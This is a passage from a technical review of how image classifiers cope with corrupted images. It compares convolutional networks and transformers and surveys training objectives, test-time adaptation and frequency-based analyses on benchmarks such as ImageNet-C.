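Vision transformers cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and process them with self-attention, which lets each patch draw information from every other patch, with weights that depend on the image. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values and uses the same filter weights for every image. A transformer could therefore, in principle, rely on the clear parts of a partly obscured image, and early comparisons found transformers more robust to corruptions than convolutional networks.

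Comparisons of corruption robustness between transformers and ResNets often used a modern training recipe for the transformer and a 2015 recipe for the ResNet. The modern recipe included mixup, random image operations and other augmentations that improve corruption robustness on their own. Some transformers had also trained on far more images.

Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to remove these differences. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they compared DeiT-S, a small transformer, with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, using the same augmentation, optimiser and training settings for both. The transformer was no longer more robust to adversarial attacks, but it still did better on ImageNet-C, which Bai and colleagues attributed to self-attention.

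The experiment does not fully support that last step, because a ResNet-50 differs from DeiT-S in more than attention. It also has smaller filters, more frequent normalisation and a different way of taking in the image. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Zeyu Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the training recipe the same and made a convolutional network more like a transformer by cutting the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and removing some of the activation and normalisation layers. The resulting networks, without attention, were at least as robust as comparable transformers. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for the advantage that Bai and colleagues found, although it may be one way to get it.

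In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto and colleagues (2022) compared strong recent convolutional networks and transformers, taking their pretraining data into account. They found no clear winner. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers, was as robust as the best transformers and sometimes more so. Their comparison provides less evidence about any single component than Zeyu Wang's does, but it is closer to the choice a developer faces.

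Recent results haven't settled whether convolutional networks or transformers are more robust. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on shifts that increase gradually. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, did better than a baseline vision transformer of similar size. It did worse than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, despite having higher clean accuracy. The two transformers have much the same architecture, so changing the training recipe was enough to reverse the ranking.

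VMamba was the most robust model in *CNS-Bench*, ahead of transformers and convolutional networks with comparable clean accuracy. It is a state-space model, which processes image patches in sequence and updates a running summary. However, the benchmark's shifts include cartoon and painting styles, which differ from noise or fog in a camera image, and models with comparable clean accuracy may still have been trained differently.

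*MuonSSM* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, replacing only the state-space components of a mixed network and keeping the attention layers and the treatment of patches fixed. It reports a lower mCE on ImageNet-C. It attributes this improvement to the new components keeping the network from overfitting to fine texture, but the result doesn't test that hypothesis.

Claims about whole architectures can also hide losses on particular corruptions. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer that processes only selected patches, loosely imitating how people direct their gaze. The paper claims consistent improvements over DeiT-S at all severities on a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, but selecting patches seems to help with only some corruptions. At the highest severity of JPEG compression, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 47.1%,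 but it fell from 25.9% to 20.9% under defocus blur and from 19.5% to 14.6% under altered contrast. Under zoom blur, the new model was worse at every severity.

### Isolating the effect of architecture

The best-controlled experiments change one layer, retrain on the same images with the same schedule, and report clean and corrupted accuracy separately. Zhang's experiment comes close. Such an experiment can show that blur pooling helps a ResNet-50 under one training recipe, but the benefit may differ in another network, as the wavelet results for VGG-16 illustrate.

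Using the same training recipe doesn't make a comparison between architecture families neutral. Optimisers and augmentation settings tuned for transformers may suit a ResNet badly, and older recipes tuned for ResNets may suit transformers badly. Researchers can give both networks the same recipe to study mechanism, or give each its best recipe to decide which network to use, and the two comparisons may lead to different conclusions. Batch normalisation creates a smaller mismatch. ResNets use it with averages stored during training on clean images, and re-estimating those averages on corrupted images can recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the architecture.

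Networks pretrained on the same data can still differ in size, which makes their architectures hard to compare. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* compares versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, all trained by OpenAI on the same data. In its driving scenario, the versions with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 had mCE values of 1.25 and 1.27, relative to 1 for a version with the transformer ViT-L/14. The transformer did better, but it is also a much larger network, and the versions differ in patch size and image resolution too. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were not necessarily more robust, but researchers still need to compare networks of equal size before they can attribute a difference in robustness to attention.

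Augmentation is the hardest factor to separate from architecture, because training on augmented images can give a network the same robustness as a change to its layers. Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10 show this for small shifts. He measured how often a VGG network assigned the same class to two randomly shifted copies of an image. Without shifted images in training, a five-value blur filter raised this agreement from 88.1% to 96.3%. Training on shifted images without the filter raised it to 96.6%, and using both raised it to 98.4%. The filter therefore added 8.2 points without the augmentation and 1.8 points with it.

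## Experiments with training objectives and adaptation during use

Besides altering the training images or the network's layers, researchers can alter the loss that training minimises. Some objectives involve searching for inputs on which the network does badly and training on those. Others limit how much its predictions, features or loss can shift when something changes. Both kinds leave the weights fixed once training ends, whereas test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the network on the unlabelled images it receives in use.

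### Searching for the worst noise

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an altered version that the network finds especially hard:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes, usually all those below a size limit called the budget. The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, typically by taking one or more steps along the gradient. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

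In this form, the search tailors each change to one image and one network, which is very unlike how sensor noise arises. For their adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues kept the min-max structure but searched over noise *distributions*:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon.$$

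A small second network, the generator, with weights $\phi$, turns Gaussian random numbers into noise of fixed total strength $\epsilon$. It doesn't receive the image, so it can't place the noise where a particular picture is most vulnerable. In the basic version it also treats every pixel separately, so it can learn only the shape of the noise distribution, such as whether to change many pixels slightly or a few pixels a lot.

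The classifier and the noise generator train in alternation. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier stays accurate on noise it has already trained on. Leaving out the earlier versions lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.1% to 48.9%. Rusak and colleagues also periodically restart the generator from scratch, in case it keeps producing only one kind of noise. In a second version, noise values can be correlated within patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which makes the noise look a little like snow.

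With the second version of adversarial noise training, ResNet-50 reached 50.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 76.1% on clean images, the same clean accuracy as with ordinary training. Most of the gain on corrupted images doesn't require a generator, because training with plain Gaussian noise had already raised accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the 12 corruption types that aren't noise, Gaussian training scored 47.1%, the second version 47.0%, and the version with the basic generator 47.7%. The search for adversarial noise therefore added little or nothing on these types. On the noise types, the averages imply that it raised accuracy from about 59% to 64%.

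The search has a clearer benefit against strong noise. Rusak and colleagues measured how much Gaussian noise they had to add before a network misclassified a typical image. The median length of the noise vector was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after Gaussian training and 137 after adversarial noise training with the basic generator. Against noise from newly trained generators, the figures were 16, 32 and 95. This tolerance of noise would be useful for a camera that works in very low light, but it isn't evidence of better performance in fog.

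### Why the adversarial budget matters

Standard adversarial training can make corruption robustness worse. When Rusak and colleagues tested a released ResNet-50 trained this way, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1%, ten percentage points below that of the normally trained network. Its accuracy on clean images was also much lower (60.5% versus 75.2% in the same test), so much of the loss on corrupted images may come from the network being worse in general.

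Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier studies had used existing adversarially trained networks, with budgets chosen for resisting attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% without adversarial training, 82.7% when each pixel value could change by one step on the 256-level brightness scale, and 73.8% with the usual budget of eight steps. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, with accuracy falling on almost all corruptions once the budget exceeds one or two steps.

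Kireev and colleagues explain the decline as a trade-off. A larger budget makes the network less sensitive to changes but reduces clean accuracy, and past some point this loss also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Even the one-step budget lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%.

It is harder to explain why adversarial training with such small changes helps, since the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are far larger. The best limit on the total length of the change was 0.1, about a tenth of the typical length of a corruption. Kireev and colleagues compare this method with training on Gaussian noise. In an image with thousands of pixel values, noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same total length, so noise training controls the average loss at that distance from the image but doesn't guarantee a low loss at smaller distances. A network that they trained only on noise with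 standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that strength and did worse with less noise. Adversarial training penalises the highest loss anywhere within the limit, so it covers the smaller distances too.

A simpler remedy is to leave half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues had done. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0% for models trained with Gaussian noise, above the 83.4% from the best plain adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues treated this result separately because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, whereas adversarial training used none of them. In their comparison, adversarial training raised average accuracy in each of the four groups of corruptions but lowered accuracy on fog and contrast changes.

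The benefit nearly disappeared on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the best budget raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%. A variant that perturbs the network's internal features instead of the pixels reached 48.8%. Adding this variant to AugMix with its consistency loss raised accuracy from 59.3% to 61.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets on the test corruptions, but report that choosing them on the benchmark's separate tuning corruptions gave the same results.

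### Stability training

A penalty for inconsistent predictions doesn't need an adversary. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, were concerned with near-duplicate images. In one of their examples, a classifier gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the two frames looked identical. Their objective pairs each image $x$ with a noisy copy $x'$:

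$$L=L_0(x)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

$L_0$ is the loss for the original task, $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. AugMix's consistency loss has the same form but uses altered copies instead of noisy ones.

Zheng and colleagues found that training on noisy copies as ordinary examples made the network fit its task badly. On a task that ranks images by similarity, the score (higher is better) fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at a noise strength of 0.1 and 5,065 at 0.2. They therefore applied the task loss only to the clean image and added a penalty when the noisy copy's output differed from the original's. Because pairing each image with a noisy copy would double the number of images to process, they used the penalty only in a final stage of training and adjusted only the last layers.

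For classification, Zheng and colleagues use the penalty $-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k$, where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities for the clean and the noisy image. They call it the KL divergence, but it equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p$, a measure of uncertainty. If the network gives two classes 50% each on both images, its predictions agree, yet the penalty is 0.69. The penalty is zero only when the network gives the same class 100% on both images. Unless training treats $p$ as fixed, the penalty therefore also favours confident predictions, which isn't obviously desirable on images that are hard to recognise.

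The network trained only on Gaussian noise, but its stabilised features detected near-duplicates better than the original ones under JPEG compression, thumbnail resizing and cropping. However, these distortions were mild, and finding duplicates is a different task from identifying an object in dense fog. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared the method with data augmentation on ImageNet classification. They report that it matched or beat augmentation for specific transformations, helped with a broader range of distortions absent from training, and depended less on the choice of settings.

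### Limiting what the features retain

An information bottleneck penalises a network for keeping details of the image that it doesn't need for the label. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) tested a version called the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which penalises information that the features carry about the image beyond what the class already implies. For a picture of a dog, this extra information includes the background and the lighting.

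Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for real photographs, so the method uses an upper bound that is easy to calculate. During training, the network adds standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to its final features $f(x)$ and classifies the result. It also learns a centre $\mu_y$ for each class. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[-\ln q(y\mid f(x)+\varepsilon)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2.$$

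The first term is the usual classification loss on noisy features, and the second pulls all images of a class towards the same point. A larger $\beta$ gives a tighter bottleneck. Noise is essential because without it the network could make the penalty small by shrinking all its features towards zero, and still tell the classes apart. The network adds no noise during use.

On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from about 0.007 to 1 cut the mean corruption error from 61.2 to 52.0. Fischer and Alemi caution that their augmentation, AutoAugment, included changes in brightness and contrast, so both networks had in effect trained on two of the test corruptions. The difference between the networks is still informative because they used the same augmentation.

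In the ImageNet experiments, Fischer and Alemi also trained ResNet-50 without AutoAugment. The bottleneck lowered its error from 24.0% to 22.8% on clean images, from 71.3% to 65.4% under Gaussian noise, from 68.3% to 65.3% under frost and from 66.3% to 64.5% under motion blur. Some of the improvement on corrupted images reflects better accuracy in general, but error fell nearly five times as much under Gaussian noise as on clean images. They selected $\beta$ by clean accuracy, whereas Rusak and colleagues tuned their noise strength to the corruptions.

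The penalty applies only to training images, so it can't directly limit where the features of a foggy photograph fall. Fog could still push a picture of a dog towards the centre for wolves. The noise in the final features may also contribute to the result, since it trains the classifier to tolerate small displacements from any cause.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the min-max idea to the weights instead of the image:

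$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|\le r}\ L(w+v).$$

The inner search finds the small change $v$ to the weights, of length at most $r$, that raises the training loss most. Suppose the loss around one solution is $w^2$ and around another $100w^2$. Both reach zero at $w=0$, but with $r=0.1$ the highest loss within reach is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, so the objective is lower for the flatter solution. In practice, the method takes one step of length $r$ along the gradient and then computes a second gradient at the new point, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

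The flat-minima theory of Yoo and Yoon gives a reason to expect some benefit on corrupted images, although the training objective doesn't include any corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* reports results for two related methods, both for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with a baseline of 39.2%. DAMP, which multiplies the weights by random factors during training, reached 41.4%. A method that combines sharpness-aware training with pruning reached 43.3%, but it also used an improved training recipe, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from flatness. Both gains are much smaller than those from AugMix or well-chosen Gaussian noise.

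### Average, worst case and quantile

Training on random noise minimises the average loss over perturbations, and adversarial training minimises the maximum. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a compromise that ignores a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations. For each image, it takes the smallest number $u$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)>u\big]\le\rho,$$

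and training minimises the average of $u$ over all images. With $\rho=0.01$, this controls the loss on 99% of perturbations and leaves the other 1% free.

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on ten equally likely perturbed copies of an image and records these losses:

| | Eight easiest copies | Ninth copy | Tenth copy | Average | Worst | Quantile ($\rho=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 each | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
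| Model B | 0.4 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model B has the better average and the better worst case, but model A has the better quantile because the quantile leaves out model A's single large loss. If that loss were 2.0 instead of 4.0, model A's average would drop to 0.30 and its quantile would stay at 0.2, so model A would be better on both measures and worse only on the worst case.

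Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, requiring robustness to most perturbations does not reduce clean accuracy, whereas requiring robustness to all of them does. They also show that adversarial learning can need arbitrarily many training examples, while their formulation needs no more than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their method beat all the baselines by six percentage points when the goal was to classify correctly at least 99% of the points in a small region around each image.

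A quantile objective can miss the low-likelihood corruptions that the developer wants to guard against, because it gives no weight to a condition whose probability is below $\rho$, whereas an average gives it a little. If the tenth copy in the table is the foggy one, the quantile selects the model that fails in fog. The objective is therefore suitable only if the developer draws perturbations from a distribution that makes the conditions of interest common, as a robustness evaluation does.

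### Selecting robust pathways

*Suppress and Diversify* tries to improve robustness by choosing among a network's internal features. It defines a pathway as the route from the input image to a single channel in a layer, and counts a pathway as robust if its output changes little when the image is corrupted. In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features declined from the early layers to the later ones, so the method targets the first stage of the network.

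During the first few passes through the training data, the method compares one stage's output on clean and corrupted images and stores the most stable set of filters found so far. It then keeps the more robust half of these filters and replaces the rest with copies of the kept ones, altered by shuffling channels and flipping or transposing the weights. In the main experiments, these filters stay frozen while the rest of the network trains as usual. The extra computation is negligible, and the finished network runs at its normal speed.

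For ResNet-50, mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 72.4, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten other corruptions, where mCE fell from 79.4 to 78.2. Adding the method to AugMix lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on ImageNet-C̄ from 74.8 to 75.4. (The AugMix network in this comparison trained for 90 passes through ImageNet, half as many as Hendrycks and colleagues used, so it may have been a weak baseline.)

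The corrupted images that guide the selection have altered contrast and added noise, both of which resemble test corruptions. The results for individual corruption types suggest that this resemblance matters. With a modern training recipe, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 66.5 to 61.5, but the three noise types and pixelation account for about four fifths of the improvement. The corruption error for contrast barely changed, and the errors for snow, fog and brightness rose by 2.4 to 3.8 points.

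Eight training runs with ResNet-18 scored between 34.2% and 37.6% on ImageNet-C, all above the single baseline figure of 32.9%. However, this spread is wider than many of the differences the paper uses to choose between versions of the method. In a comparison of training methods for ResNet-50, the version with strong augmentation reached 46.3%, below the scores that Rusak and colleagues measured for AugMix and Gaussian noise from the same baseline.

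### Softer labels for distorted images

Strong augmentation can remove the very content that the label describes. Label smoothing makes the target less certain, for example 90% dog with the remaining 10% spread over the other classes. Adaptive label smoothing lowers the target further for stronger distortions. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested several rules, including

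$$\text{label confidence}=1-\phi^2(1-p_{\min}),$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the distortion from 0 to 1 and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest confidence allowed. With $p_{\min}=0.7$, a half-strength distortion gives a confidence of 92.5%. With $p_{\min}$ at the level of chance, which is 1% for 100 classes, the same distortion gives about 75%, and at full strength the label carries no information.

The method worked when training used one kind of distortion. It improved accuracy with random erasing, which blanks out part of the image, and allowed larger areas to be blanked. It also generally helped with added noise. To test whether the benefit held with more kinds of distortion, the team added the operations in TrivialAugment one after another. The gain shrank as the number of operations grew and eventually became a loss, especially on corrupted images.

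When training used all of TrivialAugment's transformations, a Wide ResNet with ordinary labels had 62.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 62.4% under the mild adaptive smoothing rule and 60.0% under the aggressive one. On TinyImageNet, the aggressive rule lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 31.0% to 26.4%. None of the improvements over ordinary labels exceeded the combined standard deviations of the runs. Siedel and colleagues conclude that developers should use adaptive smoothing only when a few similar transformations dominate the training data.

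### Replacing stored statistics

The simplest form of test-time adaptation re-estimates the statistics that batch normalisation stores during training. Each batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the stored values no longer fit if a corruption shifts or rescales the features.

Suppose a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images. If it equals 3 in one image, its normalised value is $(3-2)/1=1$. If low contrast halves all the responses, the feature becomes 1.5, and normalising it with the stored clean-image statistics gives $(1.5-2)/1=-0.5$. A batch of low-contrast images has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so normalising with the batch's statistics gives $(1.5-1)/0.5=1$, the same value as for the clean image.

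Statistics from a small batch are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the stored and current values:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,\qquad
\bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The subscript $s$ marks the stored statistics and $t$ those of the current batch of $n$ images. The setting $N$ determines how much weight the stored statistics get. With $N=16$ and a batch of 64, the current images get 80% of the weight. In the example above, the feature would then be about 0.47, roughly two thirds of the way from the wrong value to the right one.

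This adjustment lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 without changing its training. For a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, mCE fell from 53.6 to 45.4. This gain is smaller, as expected if augmentation had already corrected part of the same problem, but the two approaches together clearly work better than either alone. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each image, so they have no stored averages to replace.

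### Learning from unlabelled images

Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, goes further and trains the network during use. There are no labels, so it minimises the entropy of the predictions:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

After each batch, Tent takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the network's predictions. More confident predictions have lower entropy. With two classes, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. Tent recalculates the batch normalisation statistics from the current images and updates only the scale and shift that follow each normalisation, which are a small fraction of the network's weights.

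The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. If the network leans towards the correct class on most foggy images, increasing its confidence strengthens the features behind those predictions. But entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct, so a confident mistake scores as well as a confident right answer. A network that assigned every image to the same class with certainty would have zero entropy, the lowest possible value. Greater confidence also doesn't mean better calibration, and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* is about the poor calibration that adaptation often produces.

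### Small batches, ordered images and long streams

In a standard benchmark test, an adaptation method receives a large, shuffled set of images with one corruption at a fixed strength. In use, images may arrive one at a time. A batch normalisation layer then has to estimate its statistics from a single image, whose content can affect the mean as much as the corruption does. A larger $N$ in the blending formula reduces the resulting estimation error but also reduces adaptation.

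The order of the images matters too. Suppose a feature equals 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. In a balanced batch its mean is 0.5, so after normalisation dogs are positive and cats negative. In a batch that contains only dogs the mean is 1, and subtracting it gives 0 for every image, which removes the signal that identified them as dogs. A video of one animal or a traffic camera at rush hour would produce batches like this. Niu and colleagues (2023) identified batch normalisation as a main cause of unstable adaptation with small batches, mixed corruptions and uneven classes. Their method, SAR, leaves out images with very uncertain predictions and adds a sharpness-aware objective to entropy minimisation.

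Errors can also accumulate because each update changes the network that makes the next predictions, so a slight bias towards one class can reinforce itself. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) introduced a test with streams of millions of images in which the corruption changes gradually. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to prevent such a collapse, eventually did worse than the same network without adaptation.

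The paper's baseline, also called RDumb, adapts in much the same way but returns the network to its original weights after every 1,000 updates. It matched or beat the existing methods on all the benchmarks in the paper. Because each reset discards useful adaptation, this result suggests that the other methods gained little from keeping their adaptations for longer. A method tested on a short stream might look better than RDumb only because the test ended before the method collapsed.

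*Suppress and Diversify*, a more recent paper, compared eight adaptation methods on a sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, with 64 images per batch. Recalculating the normalisation statistics gave 31.5% accuracy, Tent 37.3% and SAR 37.8%. EATA, which skips unreliable and redundant images and penalises large changes to important weights, reached 42.1%. Robust mean teacher, which keeps a slowly changing average of the network's weights, reached 42.2%. Starting from a network trained with pathway selection improved all eight methods by between 0.4 and 3.2 points and left their order unchanged. The choice of adaptation method therefore made a much larger difference than the training tactic. These results come from one sequence of corruptions and don't show which methods would stay accurate on a stream as long as those in *RDumb*.

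### What adapted and unadapted scores measure

An unadapted network's score measures how well it handles a corruption on first encounter. The network processes each test image independently, so the order and number of images don't affect its predictions. An adapted score measures performance after the network has processed other images with the same corruption. Without labels, the network can't learn the right answers directly, but it can learn how fog, for example, changes its features. By the later part of the test, a corruption held out of training is therefore no longer unfamiliar.

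Comparing an adapted network with an unadapted one from another paper can't show which training method is more robust. A fair comparison would apply the same adaptation to both networks, or to neither. It would also use the same batch size, stream order, stream length and reset rule, because each of these can change the result.

Whether adaptation helps against a rare corruption depends on whether the corrupted images are scattered or arrive together. If fog affects 0.5% of images at random, only about a quarter of 64-image batches contain a foggy image, and the batch statistics mostly describe clear weather. The network then has almost no chance to adapt, even if it scores well on a test set made entirely of foggy images. If the same 0.5% comes from a few foggy mornings a year, a car's camera may record thousands of foggy images in a row. Adaptation could then help for most of the drive,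 but performance on the first images would still depend on what the network learned in training.

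## Tests on corruptions unlike the training augmentations

Most of the scores so far come from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, whose corrupted images can resemble the images a tactic trains on. To find out whether a gain extends to unfamiliar corruptions, researchers need to measure this resemblance, which the names of corruptions don't reliably indicate. One approach compares the frequencies that two image changes affect, and another compares their effects on a network's internal features.

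### Adding noise at a single frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, which look like stripes of different widths and directions. Broad stripes have a low frequency and make up large shapes and gradual changes in brightness. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and make up fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used these patterns to study why training on Gaussian noise had made classifiers worse in fog and under altered contrast, as Ford and colleagues had found. They added one wave at a time to each test image:

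$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern with norm 1 and with frequency and direction set by $i$ and $j$, $v$ is the strength of the noise, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. Repeating the test for every wave at the same strength gives a map of error rates, with the lowest frequencies (broad stripes) at the centre and the highest (fine stripes) towards the edges. High error in part of the map indicates that the model is sensitive to the frequencies there.

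An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had high error at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the error at higher frequencies but increased it at the lowest.

Yin and colleagues' explanation is that both methods push a network to rely on coarse patterns. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, whereas photographs are much stronger at low frequencies, which correspond to coarse patterns. If a coarse pattern has strength 10 and a fine one has strength 0.5, noise of strength 1 hardly affects the first but obscures the second. A network trained on noisy images therefore gains little from using fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the coarse patterns that the network depends on.

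The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in percent and averaged over the five severities, fit this account fairly well:

| Tested on | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
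| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

The average for Gaussian noise training rose by 5.6 points even though accuracy fell by 18 points in fog and 25 under altered contrast.

Yin and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly by filtering high frequencies out of a network's input, which forced it to use coarse patterns. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% under Gaussian blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under altered contrast. The network hadn't been trained on noise, so relying on coarse patterns is enough to produce this trade-off.

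However, training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always help against that corruption. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse patterns, because so much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies. Fog also reduces contrast, an effect that adding random noise doesn't reproduce.

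AutoAugment, a varied mix of image operations, avoided the trade-off in this test. The team had removed its brightness and contrast operations, but AutoAugment normally also includes equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness levels, so its 13-point gain on contrast may not reflect transfer to an unfamiliar corruption.

### Measuring the distance between augmentations and corruptions

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows how an augmentation can imitate a corruption formally excluded from training. The researchers trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on one type of basic operation, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained on geometric operations did much better than an ordinary network, but those trained on colour operations did not.

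This is probably because AugMix's training procedure sometimes averaged several altered copies of an image, which can create blur. For example, if a row of pixels has one bright point, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, shifting it by one and two pixels gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The average of the three rows is 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, which is what a camera would record if it moved steadily across three pixels.

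To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues represent an image change $t$ by its average effect on a network's features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer for image $x$, in a network trained with only the standard augmentation. Two changes are similar if their values of $f$ are close, even if the software that produces them is completely different. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

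$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large random sample of changes from the scheme. In words, it is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest augmentation in the sample.

The minimum distance matters because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose the features have only one dimension, the corruption is at 10, and a scheme produces augmentations at 0, 2 and 9. Their average is 3.7, which is 6.3 away from the corruption, but the closest one is 1 away. Mintun and colleagues checked this by training on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none was left in the mixture.

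The main experiment used nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change colours. Each operation can be included or left out, which gives $2^9=512$ augmentation schemes. The researchers trained a network with each scheme and compared the network's errors on CIFAR-10-C with the scheme's minimal sample distance, calculated from 100,000 sampled augmentations.

The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. (It would be 1 if a closer scheme always had a lower error.) The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features represent brightness poorly because it already varies so much between ordinary images.

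The correlation could have another cause, because a scheme with more operations produces more varied images, which may help in general and also makes it more likely that one of them will be close to a given corruption. A second experiment partly addresses this. The team drew 100,000 augmentations from AugMix and trained networks on subsets of them. A network trained on only about 100 of the augmentations closest to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions did about one percentage point better than one trained with all of AugMix. Networks trained on the most distant augmentations did about five points worse. Similarity to the test corruptions therefore accounts for part of AugMix's score, even though AugMix contains none of them by name.

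### ImageNet-C̄

If similarity explains some of the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar. Mintun and colleagues built such a test, ImageNet-C̄, from image filters and noise patterns available online:

1. They programmed 30 new corruptions at ten strengths, all mild enough for people to recognise the images.
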